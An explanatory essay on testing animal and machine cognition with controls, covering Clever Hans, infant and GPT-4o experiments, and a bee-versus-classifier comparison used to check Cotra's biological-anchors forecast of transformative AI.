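Animals can also get the same score in different ways. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation. Pigeons on a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but when there were up to 768 they learned the general matching rule, which also works for new pictures.

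Higher scores do not necessarily make a machine more like an animal, either. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that image networks once grew more similar to primates as their accuracy improved. On three benchmarks, this similarity has levelled off or declined as networks reached and passed human accuracy.

### What Clever Hans was doing

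Clever Hans, a horse, is the best-known case of getting the right answer by the wrong rule. In 1904 he was famous in Germany for doing sums, reading, telling the time and recognising music, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. Fraud seemed unlikely because Hans could perform without his owner, von Osten, and an official investigation that year found the abilities genuine.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes tests in which he alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. For sums, he and von Osten each whispered one number to the horse, so neither knew the total.

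| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around them. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. If Pfungst had counted these unclear tests as tests without sight, as von Osten did, Hans would have seemed to answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner.

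Pfungst then watched the questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. This head movement was the main cue, although retellings often say that Hans read people's faces.

Finally, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the twentieth tap, and Hans tapped 20. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst bent down to write a note. A mimic deceives a receiver in the same way, but Pfungst did it to identify the rule Hans was following.

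Hans seemed to have many abilities, but one rule produced nearly all his tapped answers. Testing him on more subjects would not have exposed this rule, because the questioner's head movements signalled the answer in every subject. The cue could also return unnoticed. In a calendar test, Hans got four of 14 dates right, and it turned out that his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers.

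### Controls for infants and language models

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers should test their systems the way psychologists test animals and infants. In her account of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recommends looking for other explanations when a system succeeds, varying the test, and studying errors as closely as right answers. One of her examples was the unintended rules that models used on ConceptARC puzzles.

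Another example comes from research on infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. This looked like an early preference for kindness. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the episodes with the unhelpful character, the babies preferred that character instead. The first team objected that the second group's changes to the scenes had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that this kind of debate through experiments is normal in psychology but rare in AI.

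Rane and colleagues' test of transitive inference in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, shows how such controls work. Transitive inference means working out that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o always answered simple questions like this correctly. The team then gave it seven-item lists, told it how neighbouring items compared, and asked about pairs from anywhere in the list.

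| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Pairs of words, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback | 40% |

In the first version, GPT-4o could answer from what it knew about animals without making any inference. The random strings removed that cue, and accuracy fell only slightly, so GPT-4o could usually follow the stated order. The reversed list set the cue against the stated order and lowered accuracy more, so GPT-4o was using both the stated order and its knowledge of animals.

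The last version copies a standard animal experiment. The model learned by trial and error which word was correct in each of six overlapping pairs, then chose between words it had never seen together. Rane and colleagues take its chance-level score as evidence that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model could reasonably treat the pairs as unrelated. If A is correct when paired with B, and B when paired with C, it follows that A is correct when paired with C only if the words have an order, and the feedback contains no mention of one. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model can make transitive inferences either, since some theories explain how animals pass it through simple learned associations.

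Controls can also reveal an ability that a bad test has hidden. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe dogs that seemed unable to track a hidden reward when someone moved it inside a container. The container was distracting them. Similarly, language models have made mistakes with large numbers partly because they receive text in chunks that can split a number in awkward places. They did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

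### A bee and an image classifier

In early 2021, guicost, then an intern at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared honeybees with an image classifier in a post on the forum LessWrong. Both had to classify pictures after seeing very few examples of each category.

In an experiment that Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2004, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose between four more pictures. During three days of training, with about 80 rewarded visits per bee, only the picture that exactly matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers then tested whether bees would choose a different picture from the same category as the sample. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

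| | Honeybees | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Four | Five |
| Accuracy | About 60% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Size of picture | About 20 by 20 pixels, as a bee sees it | 32 by 32 pixels |
| Calculations per picture | About 20 billion | About 20 million |

By guicost's estimate, the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. From the list of classifiers, guicost picked the least accurate because its score was closest to the bees' score. Others scored up to about 90%.

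The bees did no better at finding exact matches than at matching categories. The post suggests they saw the pictures too poorly to do better. They may also have matched some coarse property that pictures in a category share, which would give similar scores on both tests. The scores alone can't show which rule the bees used, or whether the classifier used the same one.

The figure for the bee's calculations is much less certain than the classifier's. A bee has about a million nerve cells and a billion connections. Using estimates made for human brains, guicost assumed that each connection carries 0.3 signals a second and that simulating each signal takes 10 calculations. Deciding when each cell should fire takes another 10,000 calculations a second. The total is

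10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 + 10⁶ × 10,000 = 1.3 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second

About a third of a bee's nerve cells are in the mushroom bodies, a region involved in vision and learning. If a bee uses those cells for five seconds, it performs about 20 billion calculations, a thousand times as many as the classifier does.

The human estimates vary so widely that using the lowest value for every quantity cuts the ratio from 1,000 to about 17, and using the highest raises it to about 90,000. The share of the region that works on the task matters just as much. One estimate is that people use 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. If bees used the same share of their mushroom bodies, the ratio of 1,000 would fall to between 3 and 100. Combining the lowest figures would make the bee about 20 times more efficient than the classifier, so the comparison doesn't firmly establish which of them needs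 less computation.

The post acknowledges most of these doubts and adds that bees seem to need far fewer practice tasks than classifiers, though evolution may have given them a head start. The researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that bees use their eyes for much more than classifying pictures, such as judging depth and detecting movement. Some of their errors might not be recognition errors, because a bee may recognize the right picture but still fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that a fairer factor for forecasting would be about 20 instead of 1,000.

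### A forecast built on animal brains

The post was written to check a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several "biological anchors", such as the size of the human brain and the total computation done by animal brains over evolution. The forecast date was when a developer could afford that much computation. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave 10% of the weight to the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

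The comparison with bees was a check on estimates of how much computation a machine needs to match a brain. If a classifier needs a thousandth of a bee's computation, transformative AI may need a thousandth of the amount estimated from the human brain. Putting this into Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035. Because the estimate was so uncertain, guicost recommended moving the date only to 2045.

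Karnofsky cited the post as evidence that AI could do the most impressive things bees do, or at least those that guicost could identify. That is a broad claim to base on one task, which guicost chose mainly because researchers had tested both bees and machines on it. Karnofsky summarized Cotra's forecast as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2055.

These dates now look late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, says Cotra was right that more computation would drive progress and roughly right about how much companies would spend on it. The main mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra's forecast had the effective computation available for training growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew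 10.7-fold. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model gives a date of around 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already moved the forecast to 2040.

The adjustment based on bees was in the right direction, but the retrospective attributes the error to something else. The conversion between brain and machine computation also matters less when progress is this fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, even a thousandfold error in the estimate of required computation would shift the date by only about three years.

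### A ceiling for one task

If a program can do a task, the task needs no more computation than the program uses. So if the classifier can match bees with 20 million calculations per picture, classifying such pictures that well takes at most 20 million, however many a bee uses and even if the two use completely different rules. This assumes that the pictures are equally hard, and guicost suspected that the bees' were slightly harder. The upper limit also excludes the computation needed to train the classifier, just as the bee's figure excludes evolution.

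A low ceiling for one task is little evidence about the rest of what a bee does, such as finding its way home, building comb and telling other bees where food is. One commenter on the post proposed a better comparison, asking how much of a bee's behaviour a robotic drone could reproduce by combining many trained networks. Even that would leave out transfer to new tasks. The bees had practised only exact matching when they began to match by category, whereas the classifier's developers had trained it to classify. A fair test of transfer would train both on exact matching and then test them on categories.

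Brain size is also a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire abilities. By Cotra's estimates, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain, yet it could write fluent text. Years later, language models still had trouble with a maze that mice handle well. The radial maze in Bugaud's test has eight arms, four of them with food, and the animal has to remember which ones it has already visited. Mice succeed about 70% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0%, and a version a tenth of its size scored 10%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%, so language models did become able to solve the maze, but only after they could write fluently.
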